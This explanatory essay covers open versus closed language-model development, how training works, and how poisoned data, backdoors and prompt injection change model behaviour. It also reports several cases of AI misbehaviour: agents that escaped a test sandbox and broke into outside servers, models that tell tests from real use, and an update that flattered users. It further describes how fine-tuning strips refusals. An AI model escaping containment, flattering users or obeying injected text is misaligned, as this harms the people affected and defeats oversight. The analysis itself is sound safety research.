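# Open and closed development of large language models and the risk of manipulated training data

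## What makes a language model open or closed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies that build them disagree about how much to release. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access, while Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, lets anyone download, run and alter its largest model. Supporters of release expect outsiders to find flaws that the developer missed. Opponents point out that a developer cannot take back a released model, and that some people who download it will mean harm. All of these companies train their models on huge amounts of text that no person has read through, much of it from the public web, where anyone can write. Someone who gets the right text into that training data may be able to change how a model behaves, whether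 or not the developer releases it.

### Weights and tokens

"Open" and "closed" refer mainly to what a developer does with a model's weights. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units that pass signals to units in the next layer, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between units. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that an algorithm adjusts these connections whenever the model makes a mistake in training. After an enormous number of small corrections, the weights hold what the model has learned and together determine its behaviour. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns, nearly all of which are weights), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).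 The file that stores them contains only numbers, and no line in it states a fact or a rule.

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. Developers measure training data by counting tokens. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the American research institute Ai2, describes five small models that the institute published in November 2026. The smallest learned from 423 billion tokens in its first training stage and the largest from 5.07 trillion.

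### How a model gets its weights

Developers start by collecting text, removing duplicates and filtering out unwanted material. They then pretrain the model, which is the longest and most expensive stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If it gave the token that came next a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then goes on to the next piece of text. The formula does not depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true, which is a large part of why manipulated data can work.

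Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. A base model may well answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Some developers add a middle stage of training on better data. Ai2 trained each Olmicro model on 100 billion hand-picked tokens after pretraining, and on another 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents.

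Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller and chosen by people. The next stage is preference training, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and the developer uses their judgements to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

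Reinforcement learning also works without human judges. As Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes it, the model tries many answers to a prompt, a scoring program gives each one a number, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program can check the result of a mathematics problem or run tests on code. This method has become a major source of models' reasoning skill. The order of the training stages is not strictly fixed, because developers go back and forth between training and testing until they are satisfied.

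All of these stages change the same weights, so data can do damage at any of them. The damage can come from a web page in pretraining, an example answer in supervised fine-tuning, a dishonest rating in preference training, or a badly built test in reinforcement learning.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The product a customer sees usually contains more than the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combined models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A filter that blocks harmful requests can be entirely separate from the weights, in which case someone who downloads the weights does not get the filter.

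### Levels of release

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that are published in full, but four levels are enough for most purposes.

At the most closed of the four, the developer offers only a service. Customers send text to the model and get text back through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send the requests). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example.

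Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them a copy of it. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring function, Google trains the model on its own servers, and the customer queries the tuned version through Google's cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, allows deeper changes to its Nova models by letting customers start from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) taken as early as pretraining and mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected.

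A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Outsiders can then run it on their own machines, examine its internal workings and train it on whatever they like, all without the developer. If the developer also publishes the training code and training data, the model is fully open, and an outsider can in principle repeat the whole process and compare the results.

| Level of release | Query | Fine-tune | Inspect weights | Read the data | Retrain from the start | Current example |
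|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | Yes, on the developer's terms | No | No | No | No | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Service with fine-tuning | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes, on the provider's servers | No | No | No | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, on one's own machines | Yes, freely | Yes | No | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights, code and data | Yes, on one's own machines | Yes, freely | Yes | Yes | Yes, given enough computing power | Olmicro 2.7B (Ai2) |

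A model's level of openness depends on how it is released, so it can change while the model stays the same. Kimi K3 was closed for its first ten days. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. On 27 July the company published the weights, which allowed other organisations to host K3 themselves.

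A developer can make a model less open after release only if it provides the model as a service. When Bengio and colleagues drew up their levels in February 2026, they used GPT-5 as their example of a service with fine-tuning. In May, however, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs from anyone, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products it is retiring. Moonshot could not withdraw fine-tuning from people who already have copies of K3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the publication of weights as the critical boundary because the developer can then no longer update filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the model down on copies that others hold.

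The cost of training limits who can use the abilities in the table's last column. Ai2 pretrained its smallest Olmicro model in about a day on one machine with eight chips, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version took about a week on 16 such machines. A university could repeat the first run and perhaps the second. Kimi K3 has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if Moonshot published all its data, very few outsiders could check it by retraining the model. Ai2 makes such work easier by publishing 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which let researchers resume a training run partway through and see when a behaviour first appeared.

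### The quarrel over "open source"

Programmers have long used "open source" for software whose human-readable code anyone may use, study, change and pass on. A language model has no obvious equivalent of source code. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition describes an open-source AI system as one that people may use, study, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. To make that possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what it calls "data information".

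Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, but does not have to publish every dataset. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it.

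The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. The developer must share open data, which anyone may copy and reshare. It must give full details of where to get public data that others can look at online, and data that they can obtain or buy. It only needs to describe data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records. These requirements are somewhat firmer than those in the definition itself, which requires descriptions and listings but does not explicitly say that open data must come with the model.

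Critics want all the training data published because, according to Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*, outsiders cannot fully reproduce a model without it, and transparency and security suffer too. The Open Source Initiative has a legal reply and a conceptual one. The legal reply is that a developer may have the right to train on a text but not to redistribute it. An article at All Things Open, a site about open-source software, cites European Union law, whose exceptions for text and data mining permit training on copyrighted material but not redistributing it. Compulsory publication would confine open-source developers to smaller datasets, while closed competitors could also train on data they may not redistribute. It would also rule out an open-source model trained on hospital records.

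The conceptual reply is that training data is not source code. Programmers change a program by editing its source, but people mostly change a model by training its weights further, which requires the training code much more than the original data. This seems right as a claim about modification, since developers routinely adapt open-weight models without having seen their training data.

The critics have the better case, however, when the aim is to check a model. If someone planted a few pages in a dataset of several trillion tokens, a truthful description of the dataset's sources and filters would not mention them, because the developer would not know about them. A complete list of web addresses would help more, although the Open Source Initiative concedes that public data degrades as links disappear. Outsiders cannot inspect data that the developer is not allowed to share. Open Future's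 *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) took a middle position, welcoming a clear statement of what does not count as open source while calling the data requirements contentious.

Most models that companies advertise as open source fail even the weaker standard. Bengio and colleagues say that "open-weight" describes most of them more accurately, because the developers withhold the training code and datasets. Meta releases its Llama models with code for running them but not for training them, and its licence restricts their use. When volunteers tested the new definition on existing models, Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral all failed because they had missing components or incompatible licences. Five models passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5, the only one of the five from a large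 technology company. The models are now old, and the Open Source Initiative cautions that the results are not certifications.

People still call models "open source" when they mean mainly that the weights are open. People's Daily Online uses the term for Kimi K3.1 Pro in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), then explains that in AI it mainly means open weights. Xinhua reports that with K3 in July, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, but its article does not mention the training data. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold things, such as privacy or a competitive advantage, but want them to say precisely what they are sharing.

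Some fully open models are larger than Olmicro. *Olmo 3*, a family of models also from Ai2, includes tools for tracing the models back to their training data, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both families are still far smaller than Kimi K3. For now, the models that outsiders can examine most completely are not the ones closest to the leading closed systems.

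### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Honest mistakes, which are common on the web, don't count as poisoning, even if a model repeats them. Some poisoning has a general effect, such as making a model praise a certain brand whenever the subject comes up. Other poisoning installs a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a situation.

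Take an invented word, "brindlewick", and imagine that a prankster publishes a few hundred web pages on which every sentence containing it leads into a verse about teapots. A developer collects the pages along with billions of others. In pretraining, the model learns that after "brindlewick" the likely next tokens concern teapots, and suppose the habit survives post-training. Asked about tax law or the weather, the model answers normally. Asked about the weather in Brindlewick, it recites a verse about teapots. The word is the trigger and the teapot habit is the backdoor. A tester who never types the word will see nothing odd, which is why, as OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns, backdoors are hard to find by testing. (OWASP is a nonprofit organisation that publishes guidance on software security.)

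Researchers describe such attacks with two numbers. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, usually counted in tokens. If the teapot pages supply 2,000 of 20 million tokens, the poison rate is 0.01 percent. The attack success rate is the share of tests containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 80 of 100 questions containing "brindlewick" produce teapots, the attack success rate is 80 percent.

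### Planted search results and hidden instructions

Two other kinds of manipulation look similar to the user but don't change the model's weights. Many chatbots search the web or a company's own files before they answer, and base part of the reply on what they find. A prankster who gets a page about teapots to the top of the search results can make the chatbot repeat it within minutes, without any training. The effect ends if the page disappears or the user turns search off.

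The other is prompt injection. A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, and it often includes material the user did not write, such as an email or a job application. An applicant could add a line in white letters on a white background telling the model to recommend them. A person reading the page would not see the line, but the model may follow it as though the user had typed it. Again the weights do not change, and the next conversation is unaffected unless it includes the same document.

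OWASP keeps separate entries for prompt injection and for weaknesses in systems that look up documents, but the categories overlap in practice. Its definition of poisoning includes tampering with "embedding data", which is text converted into lists of numbers so that a system can find relevant passages later. This tampering can happen without any change to the model's weights. A chatbot's operator can quickly delete a bad document from its search index, but a developer that discovers poisoned pages after training has to deal with weights that those pages have already changed. The same web page can mislead a chatbot that finds it in a search and later poison another model whose developer collects it for pretraining.

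## Does openness lead to better scrutiny?

Programmers who publish their source code expect strangers to read it and report mistakes. The programmer Eric Raymond gave this idea its slogan in the 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Supporters of open models make much the same argument about language models:

1. Far more people can examine a published model than any developer could hire, and they bring different kinds of knowledge.
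2. They all have the same model, so one group can repeat another's experiment and check the result.
3. They can test what the developer says about the model instead of taking its word.
4. Some of them will actually look, will recognise a flaw when they see it, and will tell others.
5. So people will find more of the flaws in published models, and find them sooner.

The weakest part is the assumption that somebody will look and will know what a flaw looks like.

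In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in detail that openness helps research. ("Foundation models" include image generators as well as language models.) They note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat studies that used them. They add that the safety measures on closed models hinder some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including how they insult each other. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made a similar argument in 2023.

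Kapoor and colleagues also point out that outsiders have often found harms that a technology's developers missed. They cite, among other works, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and counted the errors, without access to weights or training data. Their study is therefore good evidence for independent testing but weaker evidence for publishing models.

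### Who decides how a model behaves

Defenders of openness also make an argument that doesn't depend on outsiders finding flaws. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't say to all its users. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the power of social media platforms, and think that people with other views should be able to change a model's behaviour for their own purposes. Bommasani and others argue in a policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), that open models also increase competition and speed up innovation.

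Relying on a few models also makes a single flaw more damaging. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two processor security flaws that affected computers worldwide because so many used the same few chip designs. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce this danger, because people customise them and the results vary. I expect the effect to be modest for hidden flaws, since thousands of customised models may be built from the same popular model and keep its flaws.

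Openness also does little to change who can afford to build a model. Meta's Llama 2 took 3.3 million chip-hours to train, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at about $6 million in early 2024, and leading models now cost far more. The chip market also stays as concentrated as before.

### The LAION-5B images

The clearest success for outside scrutiny involved images rather than text. The nonprofit LAION let anyone download LAION-5B, an index of links to about 5.8 billion images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

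American law bars most researchers from viewing child sexual abuse images, so David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had to find them without viewing them. He started with links that LAION's software had marked as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view the material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched for pictures that closely resembled the confirmed ones. He found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

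LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, while Thiel calls his count a significant undercount. Both can be right, since LAION's limit covers only images that child-protection organisations already knew about.

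Thiel could do all of this without anyone's permission, as defenders of openness promise. But the scrutiny was slow. In 2021, a LAION engineer wrote that there was "no guarantee" LAION's filters had caught everything. 404 Media reports that somebody flagged a suspicious entry in August 2022 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and that a LAION engineer replied seven months later. LAION complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months.

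Fixing the problem was harder than finding it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset has no central host who could clean every copy or stop people from sharing them. Thiel concluded that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download.

Insiders can audit data too. When Google's researchers examined LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from the same group, they found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged it unfit for public use. With a closed dataset, though, the public learns of such findings only if the company chooses to publish them.

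This success may not carry over to poisoned text. The confirmed links made up 0.000017 percent of LAION-5B, so outsiders can find something extremely rare in an open dataset. But they relied on fingerprints of known images that child-protection organisations had spent years collecting. Nobody has a similar collection for poisoned documents, and an attacker can always write new ones.

### Tracing an answer back to the training data

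Published data also lets people start from a model's answer and look for matching text in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in the answers of Ai2's OLMo models that also occur word for word in their training data. For the largest model tested, the tool searched 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through post-training.

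The tool depends on an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the index, checks which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the process within that half. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. One search from each position in the answer finds the longest matching passage that starts there. For an answer of *L* tokens and training data of *N* tokens, the work grows roughly as *L* log *N*. Comparing every possible passage with the whole training data would take about *L*² scans of all *N* tokens.

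Most matches are uninformative because phrases like "one of the most" appear everywhere. The program estimates how rare each passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. It keeps the rarest passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. The whole search takes 4.5 seconds on average. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open web pages from its training data that contained the same words and judge how reliable those pages were.

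A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. A model can also use what it has learned without repeating it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's answers to moral questions and found little copied text in any language. Of the matching text, 86 percent was in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 percent in its decisions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke the match, so on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

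Suppose a tester types "brindlewick" into a fully open model and gets the verse about teapots. OLMoTrace would probably lead the tester to the prankster's pages, because the verse appears there word for word. It would help much less if the poisoned pages had trained the model to favour a certain company and the model did so in its own words. The tester also has to happen to try "brindlewick" first, so the tool is best suited to investigating behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

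### Experiments on published models

Much of what researchers know about poisoning comes from models whose developers published the training recipe. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used Ai2's training code for OLMo and 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo models, so the team could poison a realistic training run without designing one from scratch. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) then repeated two of the attacks on a newer OLMo model. The triggers changed the behaviour of the poisoned model and had no comparable effect on the ordinary version, as the earlier work would predict. Defenders of openness have this sort of independent check in mind, and it would have been much harder if the first team had used a secret recipe.

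*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used Pythia, EleutherAI's family of fully open models. EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training, along with the values that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. The researchers could therefore load a model from halfway through its training, add poisoned text, and continue as though the original run had never stopped. They tried many mixtures of clean and poisoned data this way without doing a full training run for each.

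The researchers used published models for only some of their experiments. For the main one, they trained 72 models from scratch. Few universities could pay for that, but the team included people from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They also poisoned a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is now shutting down. Attackers can also use published recipes to rehearse their attacks.

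### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Publishing a model's weights lets more people experiment on it, but weights are harder to check than code. Someone who suspects a fault in a program can read the code, find the faulty line and propose a better one. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, which researchers can analyse with special methods but cannot read through to see what the model will do.

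Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Programmers can usually fix a software bug completely and send out an update. Model developers may not know what causes a failure, and a fix often works only partly. People who have downloaded the weights may never install a corrected version, and some will have a reason not to, because a safety update often removes something the old version could do.

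The same paper opposes releasing some highly capable models, but it concedes that openness helps most with complicated safety problems, where nobody knows in advance what to test for. Some behaviours appear only after people fine-tune a model or connect it to other software, sometimes months after release. A large group of outsiders with access to the weights is well placed to find them.

People can read training data, but there is too much of it to read in full. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 100,000 years of full-time work to read OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens. People instead search the data with programs, which find only what someone thought to search for.

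Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that this limits the case for openness. Without the data, outsiders cannot tell whether a model copied a bias from its training text or amplified one that was already there, or whether it scored well on a test because the data contained the answers. A 2023 index found that developers of major open models tended to disclose more about their work than closed developers did, but releasing a model's weights doesn't oblige a developer to disclose anything else.

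*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives examples on both sides. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the leading ones. But access to weights has not settled how well filtering training data works. Some studies found that removing dangerous biology from the data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of it, while another found that filtering did not work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Researchers struggle to explain the difference because developers often don't report how much text they removed.

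### The xz Utils backdoor

A backdoor can be hidden even in ordinary code that is open to the public. Most Linux systems include xz Utils, a free program for compressing files. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Over the next two years Jia Tan won the trust of the volunteer who ran the project and became one of its maintainers, with the power to publish new versions. The version that Jia Tan released in February 2024 contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it let whoever held a particular secret key run commands through the remote login service, which worked as usual for everyone else.

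Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. He was testing other software, not reviewing xz, when he noticed that logins took half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to xz. Linux distributors quickly withdrew the bad versions, which had reached test releases but not the stable systems that most servers run.

Openness helped Freund a great deal. He could take the program apart on his own machine without asking anyone, and other people could confirm his findings within hours. But no one reading the code had caught the backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful part as compressed test files, which reviewers had no reason to open, and had put the script that activated it only in the packaged download, not in the public code repository that reviewers normally read.

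Model weights are more like the test files that hid the xz Utils backdoor than like the code around them. A backdoor in a model may also lack a warning sign like the half-second delay that exposed the one in xz Utils, because the model can behave normally until someone uses the trigger. Researchers have methods for finding hidden behaviour in weights, but results so far are mixed. Finding the xz Utils backdoor took luck and one curious engineer, so it seems unwise to rely on public scrutiny alone to find backdoors in models.

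### Testing by invitation

Defenders of closed development say that outsiders can examine a model without everyone getting a copy. Seger and colleagues suggest that a developer could hire outside specialists to attack the model before release, pay people who report problems, or give approved researchers special access that includes fine-tuning. It could also let a few vetted groups download the weights, though one of those groups might leak them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became the independent organisation METR, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in 2023.

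Ordinary users can find faults in closed models as well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that the company could not have recalled gpt-oss in the same way.

Invited testers can in principle see more than someone who downloads an open-weight model, including the training data and internal records, and they can question staff. But they usually have less time, and they depend on the company to give them access and let its employees talk to them. Testing before release has also become less reliable, according to Bengio and colleagues, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

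A dispute at OpenAI shows why that matters. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

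OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain further. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

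It is not clear from public information who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited, and METR did publish its findings. But an invited evaluator often needs to question people whom the company can dismiss, and by Korbak's account OpenAI fired him over how he talked to METR. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Staff may also now be more careful when they answer evaluators. Moonshot has no such power over someone who tests a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, but that tester cannot question Moonshot's staff or read the training data. Some jurisdictions have begun to pass laws that require audits, which could give outside testers a right of access.

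## Does openness enable misuse?

Moonshot cannot control downloaded copies of Kimi K3, so it cannot stop people from testing them or using them to commit crimes. The developer of a closed model has more options. For its Astra model, OpenAI set stricter limits on cyber requests from accounts it considered high-risk, and gave its monitoring systems more context about what those users were doing. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

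### What a developer gives up

If OpenAI published Astra's weights, it would lose the account limits and the monitoring, along with any filters that run separately from the model.

Refusals are part of the weights, which makes them harder to remove, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly undone safety training within dozens of steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of examples.) When independent teams attacked the methods designed to resist this, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Others can download the versions they share, so only one person has to do the work.

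Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals. The framework is a useful source because Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models, helped write it.

Websites such as Hugging Face can take down a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users but not people who already have copies. People were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Attackers can also study an open-weight model in private to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

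Weights that a developer keeps private could still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could use the stolen weights as freely as anyone can use downloaded open weights, and would probably have a more capable model.

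### The marginal-risk test

Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before language models existed, and a model that helps them write one more adds little. Supporters of open release therefore want to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing it in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
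2. Estimate how serious the threat already is without the open model.
3. List the defences that already limit it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse than closed models, search engines and other existing tools do.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) sets out steps for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond existing technologies. It applies these steps to published research and finds that the research does not establish the marginal risk for several common worries, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

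### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure what attackers could do with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. This is a fixed limit that applies whatever else is available. For biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question, the marginal-risk test, is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

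In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. Extra training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while keeping its general abilities. They also trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser to solve them.

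The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The retrained model was generally stronger than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though on three of the four tests at least one of them came close. In outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

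Retraining the model for cyberattacks, using 264 hacking puzzles, barely changed its scores on harder puzzles, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small and released the model. The evidence supports that conclusion for August 2025, but the study had gaps. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Finally, they compared only test scores, which left out the third and fifth steps of the marginal-risk test. Those steps would have covered defences such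 as screening DNA orders.

The estimated risk also depends on which model is used for comparison. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, on the assumption that a determined attacker could get past the safeguards on the public one. If closed models become much harder to jailbreak, that assumption weakens and an open-weight model of the same ability adds more risk. Zhang argues more generally that marginal-risk results can mislead because people rarely agree on a baseline.

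### Small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues object that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one adds an acceptable amount. Suppose every developer agrees to release a model only if it scores no more than three points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the best score is 40, the first release can raise it to 43, and the next can raise it to 46. After ten releases the best score could be 70, even though every developer followed the rule.

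Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold is based on absolute risk, because it does not change when a competitor releases a new model. But a threshold protects the public only if all leading developers have one. Once any of them publishes a model above it, the rest can truthfully say that their releases add little risk.

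The marginal-risk test is still useful for answering exaggerated claims about a single model, but it works badly as the only rule for release because each release changes the baseline against which the next is judged.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data for some of them.

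The filter used a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. It flagged any training document with at least two of them. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.42 percent of the documents in pretraining. For the last 50 billion tokens, the researchers also tried a less strict version, using a small language model to select which flagged documents to remove. That reduced the share removed at this stage from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

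The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original questions, when guessing should score 25. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

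The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke "circuit breaking", a leading safeguard that developers add after pretraining, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

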